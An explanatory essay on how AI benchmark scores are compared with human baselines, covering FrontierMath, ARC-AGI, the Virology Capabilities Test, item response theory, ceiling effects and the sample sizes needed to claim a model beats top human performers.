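Majority answers can move either way. If five people each have a 60% chance of getting an item right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, it is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions that most people can answer and hurts on those that most people can't. (For numerical estimates, the closest equivalent is the median, which is how studies often combine the predictions of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of forecasting world events.)

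### Eight teams on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. To get a human baseline, Epoch held a contest at MIT in 2025 with about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to solve 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150.

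The average team solved 19% of the questions, and 35% of the questions were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, the leading model on FrontierMath at the time, solved 22%. The model therefore did slightly better than the average team but far worse than all the teams combined.

The average team solved 4.4 questions, o4-mini solved five, and the teams generally solved between three and six. Epoch treats o4-mini's lead of about half a question over the average team as a tie. The best teams were probably one question ahead of o4-mini, which is also a small gap.

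Together, the teams solved eight questions, including all five that o4-mini solved, and no team solved the other fifteen. If each team had independently had a 19% chance of solving each question, the formula above would give a union of 81%. The actual union was 35% because the teams mostly solved the same questions. On average, more than four of the eight teams solved each of the eight questions. Eight more teams of the same kind might not have raised the union by much.

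Epoch saw problems with both human figures. No team had a specialist in all four of the advanced fields in the contest (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory), so the average understates what a fully staffed team could do. The union overstates it, because on questions that every team was qualified to answer, people had eight attempts and the model had one. Epoch estimated a human score between the two, at around 20% to 30%. Researchers who want to keep the union could give the model eight attempts too and count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, though eight runs of one model may resemble each other more than eight teams do.

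The choice of questions also complicates the comparison. Epoch picked seven general questions that strong undergraduates could attempt and sixteen advanced ones to suit the specialists attending. This gave people an advantage over a model that has to handle all of mathematics, but Epoch wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. The selection also made the contest harder than the full benchmark, since 70% of the contest questions were at research level, compared with 40% of the benchmark.

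Epoch tried to correct for this by giving each difficulty level the same weight it has in the full benchmark. The average team's score rose to about 30% and the union to 52%. But the same correction gave o4-mini about 37%, nearly double its actual score of 19% on the full benchmark. The two corrected human scores can't be checked this way and don't deserve much confidence, as Epoch acknowledges. It still considered 30% to 50% the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark.

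Time per question also differed. A team of five had about an hour of one person's time for each question if its members divided up the work, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes. Epoch thought people might do substantially better with more time, so the contest doesn't show how well these teams would do with a week instead of an afternoon.

Models have since scored well above the level at which these choices decided the outcome. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, a later set of problems harder than the three tiers in the contest.

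### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet introduced the original version in 2019 as a test of reasoning that needs very little prior knowledge.

The designers describe the human score as 100%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains that at least two people solved each task in two attempts or fewer. This is a union that requires two people to solve each task instead of one. In the table of five people, the same rule would give 60%, because only one person solved each of the last two items.

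No participant scored 100% on ARC-AGI-2, because no participant took all of it. The 407 people made 13,405 attempts, about 33 each, at 1,848 test grids, many of which the designers later dropped. The study therefore doesn't directly show what the best participant would have scored on the full test.

The original ARC-AGI-1 has a different kind of human score. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's competition, two people took the private test and scored 97% and 98%. Together they solved every task, so combining their results adds only two points to the better score. The second version is much harder for people, although comparing 98% on the first with 100% on the second might suggest that it is slightly easier. People could solve many of the original puzzles almost at once, while successful solutions in the newer study took a median of 2.2 minutes.

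Average human performance on ARC-AGI-2 was far below 100%, though the figure depends on what one averages. People succeeded in 62% of attempts across all the tasks the designers tried out. Chollet and colleagues also report 66% for attempted test grids and 75% when they aggregate by task. Epoch AI gives an average human score of 60%. The designers put the tasks that most people solved easily into a public training set, so an average that includes those tasks overstates human performance on the evaluation tasks used to rank models.

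The best score on ARC Prize's results page in November 2026 was 95.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2. That is 4 points below the union and about 36 points above Epoch's figure for the average person. Only the comparison with the average person is evidence of how the model ranks among people.

Chollet and colleagues had a good reason to use the union, because they wanted to show that people with no special training can solve the puzzles. If some puzzles were impossible or had several equally good answers, even a perfect reasoner would score below 100%, and nobody could tell whether a model's failures came from its own limits or from flawed puzzles. If two people independently reach the intended answer, that is decent evidence that a puzzle is fair. An average is much less useful here, because 60% could mean that everyone finds the puzzles moderately difficult or that four in ten puzzles are flawed.

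But the rule also determines which puzzles enter the benchmark. The designers dropped those that fewer than two people solved, so the human score on the rest was bound to be 100%. A puzzle that passes can still be hard for most people. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two succeed and the puzzle gets in. If one person in five can solve it, the chance is 62%.

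Using the union as a human baseline gives people many attempts and counts only the best one, which is the objection Epoch raised about FrontierMath. The obvious remedy is to pool the models too. A panel of GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 would score at least GPT-6.2's 95.8%, and more if either of the others solves a puzzle that GPT-6.2 misses. I would use the 100% only to show that at least one person solved each puzzle, and compare the models' scores with the average human score or, better, the distribution of individual results.

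### The baseline for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 short games, played on a grid one move at a time. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The foundation tested candidate games on members of the public in San Francisco and kept only those that at least two people completed, usually out of about ten. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants.

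The foundation has published the human results for the 25 public games, so anyone can combine them in other ways. People completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The union, which counts a game as solved if anyone completed it, is 100% by design. Only six of the 25 games had a completion rate above 50%, so a score based on what most players can do would be 24%. Completion ranged from all ten people who tried "r11l" to two of the 14 who tried "bp35". The foundation made the private games, on which it ranks models, significantly more difficult than these for both people and AI.

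The official score instead compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline for each level of each game. The foundation ranks the people who completed a level by their number of actions and uses the middle person as the baseline (the third of five, or the third of four). It then divides this person's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a player who matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%.

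The baseline for each level was originally the second-best person's performance. The foundation changed this because it depended too much on luck. On at least one level, players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100% overall. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

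The new baseline is the median of the people who finished the level, although it is often called the median human. On the last level of "bp35", the baseline is the slower of two finishers, who did better than 12 of the 14 people who tried the game, putting them at the 86th percentile. On the last level of "r11l", which everyone finished, the baseline is the sixth of ten, at the 40th percentile. A score of 100% can therefore mean matching an outstanding player in one game and a slightly below-average one in another. As with the bar exam, people who fail drop out of the comparison group, but here the share who drop out changes from level to level.

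When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This result is stronger than it sounds because the median leaves out everyone who got stuck. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

Those scores come from a setup that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Scores are lower under the foundation's standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result, 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. I think the setup that preserves reasoning is closer to a fair test for comparing models with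 people, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move.

Neither setup shows whether a model beats the best players. Because the total can't exceed 100%, a model that is slightly more efficient than the typical finisher may get the same score as one that is more efficient than anyone. The foundation records the fewest actions anyone needed on each level on their first try, but different people set these records, so combining them doesn't give any one person's performance. To compare a model with the best individual, researchers would have to track each player through whole games and count how many players the model beats.

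## Putting people and models on one scale

Researchers can rank people and models by raw score only if everyone answered the same questions. Experts rarely do, because their time is expensive and a specialist in one field can answer few questions from another. On a benchmark with several hundred items, each expert usually answers a different small set. These sets can differ in difficulty, so someone who scored 50% on one may be less skilled than someone who scored 30% on another.

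### Matched subsets

The simplest solution is to score the model on the same questions each expert answered, then count how many experts it beats. For example, if four experts each answer a different set of 20 questions, the model gets four scores, one to compare with each expert's.

| Expert | Expert's score | Model's score on the same items | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | Model |
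| B | 50% | 60% | Model |
| C | 20% | 15% | Expert |
| D | 15% | 20% | Model |

When the model and each expert are compared on the same questions, the model beats A, B and D, but not C. Its score over all 80 questions is 41%, which is higher than the raw scores of C and D but not those of A and B. A and B scored high because their questions were easier, and the model also did better on those questions.

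The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety in 2025, uses this method. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions about practical laboratory work. The organisers kept the 322 that passed review by other experts and that non-experts couldn't answer with a web search. For the human baseline, virologists with internet access answered subsets tailored to their declared specialties. They had not written or reviewed the questions they were given, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

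The experts averaged 22.1% on questions from their chosen areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on all 322 questions. Because these averages cover different sets of questions, they don't show that o3 doubled the experts' score, though people often quote them together as if they did. When o3 was compared with each expert on that expert's own subset, it beat 94% of them.

SecureBio's announcement doesn't give the number of experts who took the test, but the published percentages imply at least 36. Between them, SecureBio and AI Frontiers report that various models beat 53%, 67%, 75%, 81%, 89% and 94% of the experts, and 36 is the smallest group that could produce all six figures. (The 94% is for o3, which AI Frontiers gives as 95%.) If there were only 36 experts, o3 beat 34 of them, and it would have missed the top tenth if two more had outscored it.

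Matching makes the test harder for the model in one respect, because the model has to beat each virologist on the methods that virologist claims to know best. It can't win through breadth alone, as it can on MMLU.

But a percentile from matched subsets depends on the experts' mix of specialties. Suppose a model beats every expert in one specialty and loses to every expert in another. The model is at the 83rd percentile if 30 of the 36 experts come from the first specialty, but at the 17th if only six do. Matching also can't rank the experts against each other, because A and C in the table have no questions in common.

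The answer key also complicates the comparison, because the correct answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio was surprised by how often individual experts missed that consensus, and suggests that models do well because their training data contain the views of many experts. If so, a model's answers are more like the majority view of a group than the answers of one excellent virologist.

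### Above every expert tested

Later models have passed all of the experts.

| Model | Score on the full VCT | Share of experts it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% | not given |

In SecureBio's April 2026 tests, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to reach what SecureBio calls the 100th percentile. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts that model at the 100th percentile on all four of the organisation's knowledge tests. In the latest figures, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the VCT and a new version that is harder to solve by shortcuts, against an expert baseline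 of 21.6%.

The 100th percentile here means that the model beat everyone who took the test, which is a much weaker claim than beating every virologist. The percentile also can't show any further progress. o3 scored 6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and beat another 13% of the experts, but a model that scored 9 points higher than GPT-5.5 would have the same percentile, because GPT-5.5 already beat everyone in the sample.

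Very short subsets cause the opposite problem. On World Class Biology, a SecureBio test of rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions in their field. Experts score under 15% on this test, according to SecureBio's Ben Mueller in an addendum to Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. Someone with a 15% chance on each question has about a 2% chance of getting both right, and no model can beat a perfect score. SecureBio still ranks GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile, which is sensible, but the ranking should require a minimum number of questions per expert.

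Models also leave questions unanswered, because they refuse some requests about biology. SecureBio's headline score for GPT-6.2 Astra excludes refused questions. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related benchmark, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.5 answered nearly every question on the test. Comparing these three scores is like comparing experts A and C.

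People who reuse the results can also easily end up comparing scores on different questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the language model Beam a score of 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 30 points above a human reference of 31%. Beam answered the full test, while the experts answered only subsets in their own fields, as the report acknowledges. SecureBio had also described the 31% as a score above the median expert's, not as the experts' average. Beam may well beat all of these experts, but finding the share it beats would require its scores on the questions each expert answered.

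### Item response theory

The alternative to matching is to estimate each question's difficulty and account for it. Psychologists have done this for decades with item response theory, a family of statistical models that put people's ability and questions' difficulty on one scale.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare AI models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The children did up to six kinds of task, including arithmetic, vocabulary and mentally rotating shapes. To avoid boring or frustrating them, the software chose each child's next item based on how well the child was doing. A ten-year-old who got 60% right may therefore have been working on fractions, while a six-year-old who got 80% right was identifying numbers. Ranking these children by percentage correct would put the younger one first.

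The simplest version of the theory is the Rasch model. It gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. It falls to 27% when ability is one unit below.

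An item's difficulty is estimated from people's answers. Suppose that, of the people who attempted two particular items, 60 solved only the first and 22 solved only the second. The comparison leaves out people who solved both or neither. Under the Rasch model, the ratio 60/22 estimates e^(δ₂ − δ₁), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the difficulties of the two items, whatever the abilities of the people involved. The ratio is about 2.7 and its natural logarithm is about 1.0, so the second item is about one unit harder than the first.

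If a different group attempted the second item and a third one, the same calculation links the third item to the first, even if nobody attempted both. Chains like this put a six-year-old and a ten-year-old on one scale even if they saw none of the same items. In practice, software estimates all the difficulties and abilities at once by finding the values that best fit all the answers. This works only if chains connect all the items. If no virologist answers questions from two specialties, the data can't show which specialty has the harder questions.

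To place a model on the human scale, researchers keep the difficulties estimated from people and find the ability that best explains the model's answers. When all the items are equally hard, this is the difficulty plus the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

θ = δ + ln(share correct / share wrong)

Suppose Anna correctly answers 80% of items with difficulty 0. Her estimated ability is ln(80/20), or 1.4. Ben gets 60% on items with difficulty 2, so his estimated ability is 2 + ln(60/40), or 2.4. A model that gets 85% on the easier items has an estimated ability of 1.7. The model has the highest raw score, but its estimated ability is between Anna's and Ben's.

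The last step is to find the percentage of people with a lower ability. If abilities follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as the examples in the rest of this section assume, Anna is at the 92nd percentile, the model at the 96th and Ben at the 99th. With real data, researchers have to estimate the standard deviation. If it were 1.5, the model would be only at the 88th percentile.

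Tan and colleagues use multiple-choice items, so they added a lower limit to the formula, equal to the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, a child whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly instead of 50%. For mental rotation, they also let items differ in how sharply each one separates stronger children from weaker ones.

### When items are hard for different reasons

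Placing a model on the human scale assumes that the items people find harder are also harder for the model. Tan and colleagues tested this for 22 models that can read both text and images, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Within each task, they correlated each item's difficulty for children with the models' accuracy on it. The correlations were mostly in the expected direction but small. Compared with the models, children did relatively well on addition and badly on fractions. Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate than three-dimensional ones, whereas the models did better on the three-dimensional ones. In the arithmetic task, the models had the most trouble counting objects in pictures.

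A model's estimated ability can depend heavily on which items a test includes. Suppose a model gets 90% right on items that are hard for people (difficulty 2) but only 60% right on items that are easy for them (difficulty −1), a pattern that would be extremely unusual in a person. Its estimated ability would be 4.2 based on the hard items alone, above more than 99.99% of people, but −0.6 based on the easy items alone, at the 28th percentile. A test with both kinds would give an estimate in between, and the test's designer could raise or lower it by changing the mix.

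Tan and colleagues did not give the models ability scores or percentiles, and their results suggest they were right not to. They used the children's ability scores to compare the mistakes that models and children make. Because abler children see harder items, they grouped the children by ability and looked at how often each group chose each wrong answer. In arithmetic, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models' answers were most like those of less able children, and the larger models' answers were more like those of abler ones. In vocabulary and in matrix reasoning, where the child completes a pattern of pictures, the match depended more on the particular model. A low correlation between how hard items are for people and how hard they are for models is a sign that the items may not measure the same thing in both, which is a wider question of validity.

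### The ceiling effect

Two of the models in that study, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every arithmetic item in the analysis right. The researchers couldn't compute a correlation for them because their scores didn't vary from item to item. Under the Rasch model, their best-fitting ability would be infinite, because the formula divides by the share of wrong answers, which is zero.

This is the extreme case of a ceiling effect, in which a test fails to separate strong test-takers because they all score near the maximum. Ability estimates become unstable well before scores reach 100%. On a test of 40 items with difficulty 0, 20 correct answers give an ability of 0 and 21 give 0.10, while 38 give 2.9 and 39 give 3.7. One lucky guess or careless slip therefore changes the estimate seven times as much near the top as in the middle.

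The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true ability. For the Rasch model, it is roughly

standard error = 1 / √(sum of P × (1 − P) over all items)

Each item adds the most information when P, the probability of success, is 50%, and almost none when success is nearly certain, because the answer is then predictable.

| True ability | Expected score on 40 items of difficulty 0 | Standard error, items of difficulty 0 | Standard error, items of difficulty 3 |
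|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 38.1 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

A 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If a model's estimated ability on the easier test is 3, the range is 1.5 to 4.5, so the model could be anywhere from about the 94th percentile up. If the same estimate comes from 40 items of difficulty 3, the range is 2.4 to 3.6, which puts the model at the 99th percentile or above. It would take about 221 of the easier items to get the same precision.

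Mistakes in the answer key also distort the best test-takers' results the most. If two of the 40 answers in the key are wrong, a flawless test-taker scores 38 and gets an estimated ability of 2.9, while an average person loses about as many points as they gain. SecureBio found a few questions on which several models consistently disagreed with the experts' key, and it isn't obvious whether the models or the experts are right.

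Harder items fix a ceiling, but researchers have to measure how hard those items are. In a random sample of 100 people, about seven would solve an item of difficulty 3, so its estimated difficulty would depend on a few correct answers. Researchers can recruit stronger people for the hard items, as long as those people also answer some of the easier ones, which keeps all the items linked on one scale.

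Eventually no stronger people are left to compare a model with. Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group until July 2026, argues that tests written by experts will then have no "dynamic range" left, because the experts can't supply the correct answers. One alternative is tasks that people can't do but can check, such as finding a new proof or predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Donoughe adds that this won't work for new ideas, theories and research directions, whose value may take years to become clear. Tasks that nobody can do also can't give the model a percentile. If every person fails an item, its difficulty on the human scale is infinite, and solving it shows only that the model did something nobody in the sample could.

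### Estimating success rates for the whole world

Some researchers have tried to extend the scale beyond the people who took the test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define an item's level by how rare it would be for someone to solve it. If a share p of the world's population would succeed, then

level = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten could solve is at level 1, one in a hundred is level 2, and one in 100,000 is level 5. A level then has the same meaning for vocabulary as for logic, which a percentage on a benchmark does not.

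Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, so the researchers had language models estimate how such a sample would score. They started with human results from five public sources, including two international school assessments (PISA and TIMSS) and a free set of reasoning tests (ICAR). For each item, they gave a language model the question, the success rate of the people tested and a description of those people. The model then estimated the success rate for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

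To check this, they gave the language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and had them estimate the rate for everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 points when the subgroup's rate was used for everyone. On TIMSS, the more varied test, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points and ranked the items less accurately than the unadjusted subgroup rates did. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroup rates.

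The real task is also harder than the check, in which the subgroup was part of the group whose rate the model had to estimate. Going from schoolchildren in countries that take part in TIMSS to all living people means estimating results for billions of adults whom no such test has ever covered. Romero and colleagues warn that the language models have Western biases and that errors grow with cultural distance.

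The levels also turned out to be unevenly spaced. An earlier framework had language models rate items from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, on the assumption that each step up makes success ten times rarer. When the researchers compared these ratings with their estimated world success rates, they found that this factor, the base, was about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention and 32 for volume (how long an item takes). For comprehension it was about 1, so items with a higher rating were hardly any harder for people. Four levels up, success is about 680 times rarer with a base of 5.1, 10,000 times rarer with a base of 10, and a million times rarer with a base of 32, so a claim that a model has reached level 4 means little without the base.

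Guessing limits the scale too. If everyone guessed on a question with four options, about a quarter of the world would get it right, which puts the question at level 0.6 with a base of 10. Ordinary multiple-choice questions therefore can't reach the upper levels without a correction for guessing, however hard they are.

A person can solve an item that few others can without having equally rare ability. One person in a million may know the name of a particular village's first schoolteacher, but knowing it doesn't put that person in the top millionth for knowledge. An item's level is most informative about a test-taker's ability when the test-taker solves nearly every item at that level.

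### Human groups on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used a different approach that avoids guessing people's answers but relies on a stronger assumption about ability. It started with the method Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method is similar to item response theory but treats whole benchmarks as items, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. (SecureBio now uses the same method for an index of biology benchmarks.) The lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models.

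| People | When the best models passed them, by the lab's estimate | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Top performers | not passed by GPT-5 | 4.53 |
| Committees of experts | not passed by GPT-5 | 2.97 |
| Domain experts | 2025 | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalists | early 2024 | 1.54 |
| Average people | late 2022 | 0.55 |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the lab's data, was at 2.81, between the experts and the committees. The lab extended the recent trend in a straight line and forecast that models would match the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% range from May 2027 to March 2028.

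That range doesn't include the uncertainty about where the top performers belong, which is probably much larger. Their position depends on two scores of 90%, one by the top player on a benchmark called GeoBench and the other by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on MATH, a set of competition problems. The medallist's score covers problems of all levels, but the lab entered it as a score on level 5, the hardest, where it would probably have been lower.

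The committee tier has similar problems. One of its two scores is the 35% of problems that at least one team solved in the FrontierMath contest, though no single team scored that high. The other is how often experts agreed with each other on a finance benchmark. The lab says that most groups have only two to four scores and that the forecast should be taken with "a grain of salt".

The lab's own results contradict the scale's underlying assumption that a single ability explains performance on every benchmark, for people and models alike. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were long hard for AI, and the method rates tests that AI does badly on as difficult. The lab got a sensible order by removing eight benchmarks. It also tried keeping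 them and filling in plausible scores for the tests each group hadn't taken, but average people still ranked too high.

A reader objected that models clearly haven't passed domain experts, since domain experts still have jobs, and that the results instead show AI handling increasingly complex tasks. The lab replied that real experts took these tests under time limits and did worse than the leading models, and that it claims nothing beyond such tests. Both points are fair, because the label "domain expert" suggests a place in a profession, but the number is an average score on a few closed-ended exams. A model that scores above 2.54 has passed that average, but the scale doesn't show what share of experts it beats.

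### How rare a person would have to be

Unlike most fields, mathematics has a series of competitions that enormous numbers of students could in principle enter. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* uses these competitions to estimate how rare a person would have to be to match AI. About 4.1 million people are born in the United States each year. Roughly 7,000 a year reach the level of the AIME, an invitational exam for strong high-school students, or one in 600. Six make the national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, or one in 680,000. On average, about one American every two years gets a perfect score there, or one in 8 million, and AI systems did so in July 2026.

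The institute then converts rarity into an IQ-style score, using a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A rarity of one in 600 corresponds to a score of 144, and one in 8 million to 177. The institute concludes that AI has a "Math IQ" of at least 177 and that at most 50 Americans perform at that level.

This treats the number of people who achieved something as the number who could have. Most teenagers never train for olympiads, and some who could do very well don't enter. The rules limit the national team to six members, even if a thousand students are good enough. The count also leaves out adults who never competed in olympiads but became excellent mathematicians. If a hundred times as many people could get a perfect score with the same training, the rarity would be one in 82,000 and the score on the common scale would be 163.

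Calculating the IQ figure also requires assuming that mathematical ability follows a normal curve more than five standard deviations from the mean, where there are almost no people to check this against. The conversion also makes big errors look small, because a hundredfold error in the count changes the score by only 14 points. The rarity itself is less misleading, though it describes success at one contest with six problems.

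The institute repeats a friend's proposal for testing AI once it has surpassed everyone. An AI would count as superintelligent if it could write questions that people can't answer, even with their usual tools, but whose answers they can easily verify. A reader pointed out that such questions can be easy to make. For example, anyone can pick a long random password, publish its hash (a scrambled version that computers can't feasibly reverse) and ask others to find the password. The institute suggests requiring that another AI could solve the problem. That rules out the hash, but the test then compares AIs with each other and no longer places people on the scale.

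## How much data a claim about the top needs

A model that outscores everyone in a study has not necessarily outscored nearly everyone in the population. The strength of the evidence depends on how many people took the test, how the researchers found them and how many questions they answered.

### Beating everyone in the sample

Let p be the share of the reference population that would beat the model on a given test. A randomly chosen person loses to the model with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n people in a random sample lose is

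(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one person in ten is better than the model. A random sample of 12 people has a 28% chance of including none of them, so a model that beats all 12 could easily be outside the top 10%. With 29 people, the chance drops to 4.7%. Researchers conventionally reject an assumption if it gives the observed result less than a 5% chance, so 29 is the smallest sample that can support a claim of "top 10%". A claim of "top 1%" needs at least 299 people.

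To find the largest p that a clean sweep leaves open, set the formula equal to 5% and solve it:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who report no complications. After 100 operations without a complication, the true risk could still be 3%. The paper gives the rule for samples larger than 30. In smaller samples, it sets the upper limit on the risk slightly too high.

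The required sample grows quickly if anyone beats the model.

| Claim | Nobody beats the model | One person does | Two people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 5 people | 8 | 11 |
| Top 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Top 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

SecureBio's percentages imply that at least 36 virologists took the Virology Capabilities Test. If exactly 36 did, GPT-5.5 beat all of them, but up to 8% of similar virologists could still be better than it. That supports "top 10%" but not "top 1%". The older o3 beat 34 of the 36, which puts it at the 94th percentile of that group, but up to 16% of similar virologists could be better than it.

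Planning for only 29 people is also risky, because a single loss leaves the claim unsupported. A model that is better than 95% of people has only a 23% chance of beating all 29. To give that model an 80% chance of showing that it belongs in the top tenth, researchers need close to 200 people and a rule that allows some losses.

These figures assume random sampling, which is rare. If people in the top tenth are half as likely as others to volunteer, they make up only about 5% of volunteers, and the researchers need 56 people instead of 29. The best people in a field are often the busiest and most expensive, so this is probably a common problem.

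No sample can show that a model beats everybody, and researchers at Google DeepMind have noted that it is hard to bound a maximum from a sample. To compare a model with the best people, researchers have to identify those people and invite them to take part.

### Twelve accountants

In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reports that frontier models beat all 12 accountants in a study by the company Mercor. All 12 were licensed certified public accountants in the US, with about five and a half years of experience on average. They completed four exercises based on closing a company's books at the end of a month, in which they searched its files for the right numbers, did the calculations and delivered a table of results. They scored about 37% on average, and individual attempts ranged from 0% to about 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts.

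Mercor hired the 12 accountants for the study, so they weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, up to 22% of accountants could still be better than the model, though the ceiling effect means those accountants could only tie with it on these exercises. The result is strong evidence that the model beats the average accountant of this kind on these exercises, but it doesn't show that the model is in the top tenth.

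The exercises are simplified versions of tasks designed to stump AI models. The designers kept adding requirements that were realistic but easy to miss, and overlooking a single number could ruin the score. They expected junior accountants to average 30% and mid-level ones 55%. Barton acknowledges that the exercises mostly test what models do best, searching files and following instructions closely, and that the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company.

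Mercor sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it benefits commercially if customers take its benchmarks seriously. According to Fortune (2026), the company says it hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year. The write-up openly describes the study's weaknesses, but an independent group should repeat the study with more accountants.

Some studies test more than enough people to rank the model among them, but don't do so. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI system with 1,258 specialists who read breast X-rays for Britain's National Health Service. The test was a mandatory part of their work, so the researchers didn't have to rely on volunteers. The system had an AUC of 0.942, against a human mean of 0.878.

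If no specialist had beaten the system, the 3/n rule would have put the limit at about 0.2%. But Taib and colleagues compared the system only with the average reader. Their figures can't be used to calculate its percentile, because the standard deviation they give, 0.029, describes how much human performance varied across ten sets of X-rays. Dividing the system's lead by it would give a z-score of 2.2, but this would not measure the system's rank among people.

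### Luck in the best score

Every score contains measurement error, which the calculations so far have ignored. This error is the difference between the observed score and the true score, which is the average the same test-taker would get over many equivalent tests. The person who comes first is usually both good and helped by an error that raised their score.

Suppose 100 people all have a true accuracy of 80% and take a test of 50 items. Most score between 74% and 86%, but the top score averages about 93%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% looks slightly worse than the top scorer, although it is better than all 100 people. It outscores everyone in only about one test in five.

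Luck also affects the model's percentile. Short tests spread people's scores out, so some people who are slightly worse than a strong model outscore it by chance. In the same example, an average of about six of the 100 people do so, which puts the model near the 94th percentile when it belongs at the 100th. With 500 items, the top human score would average about 84%, and the model would almost always score higher.

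When real differences between people exist, a high score reflects both ability and luck. Only the ability carries over to the next test, so people who did extremely well tend to score closer to the average next time. This is regression to the mean. A simple estimate of someone's true score is

group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

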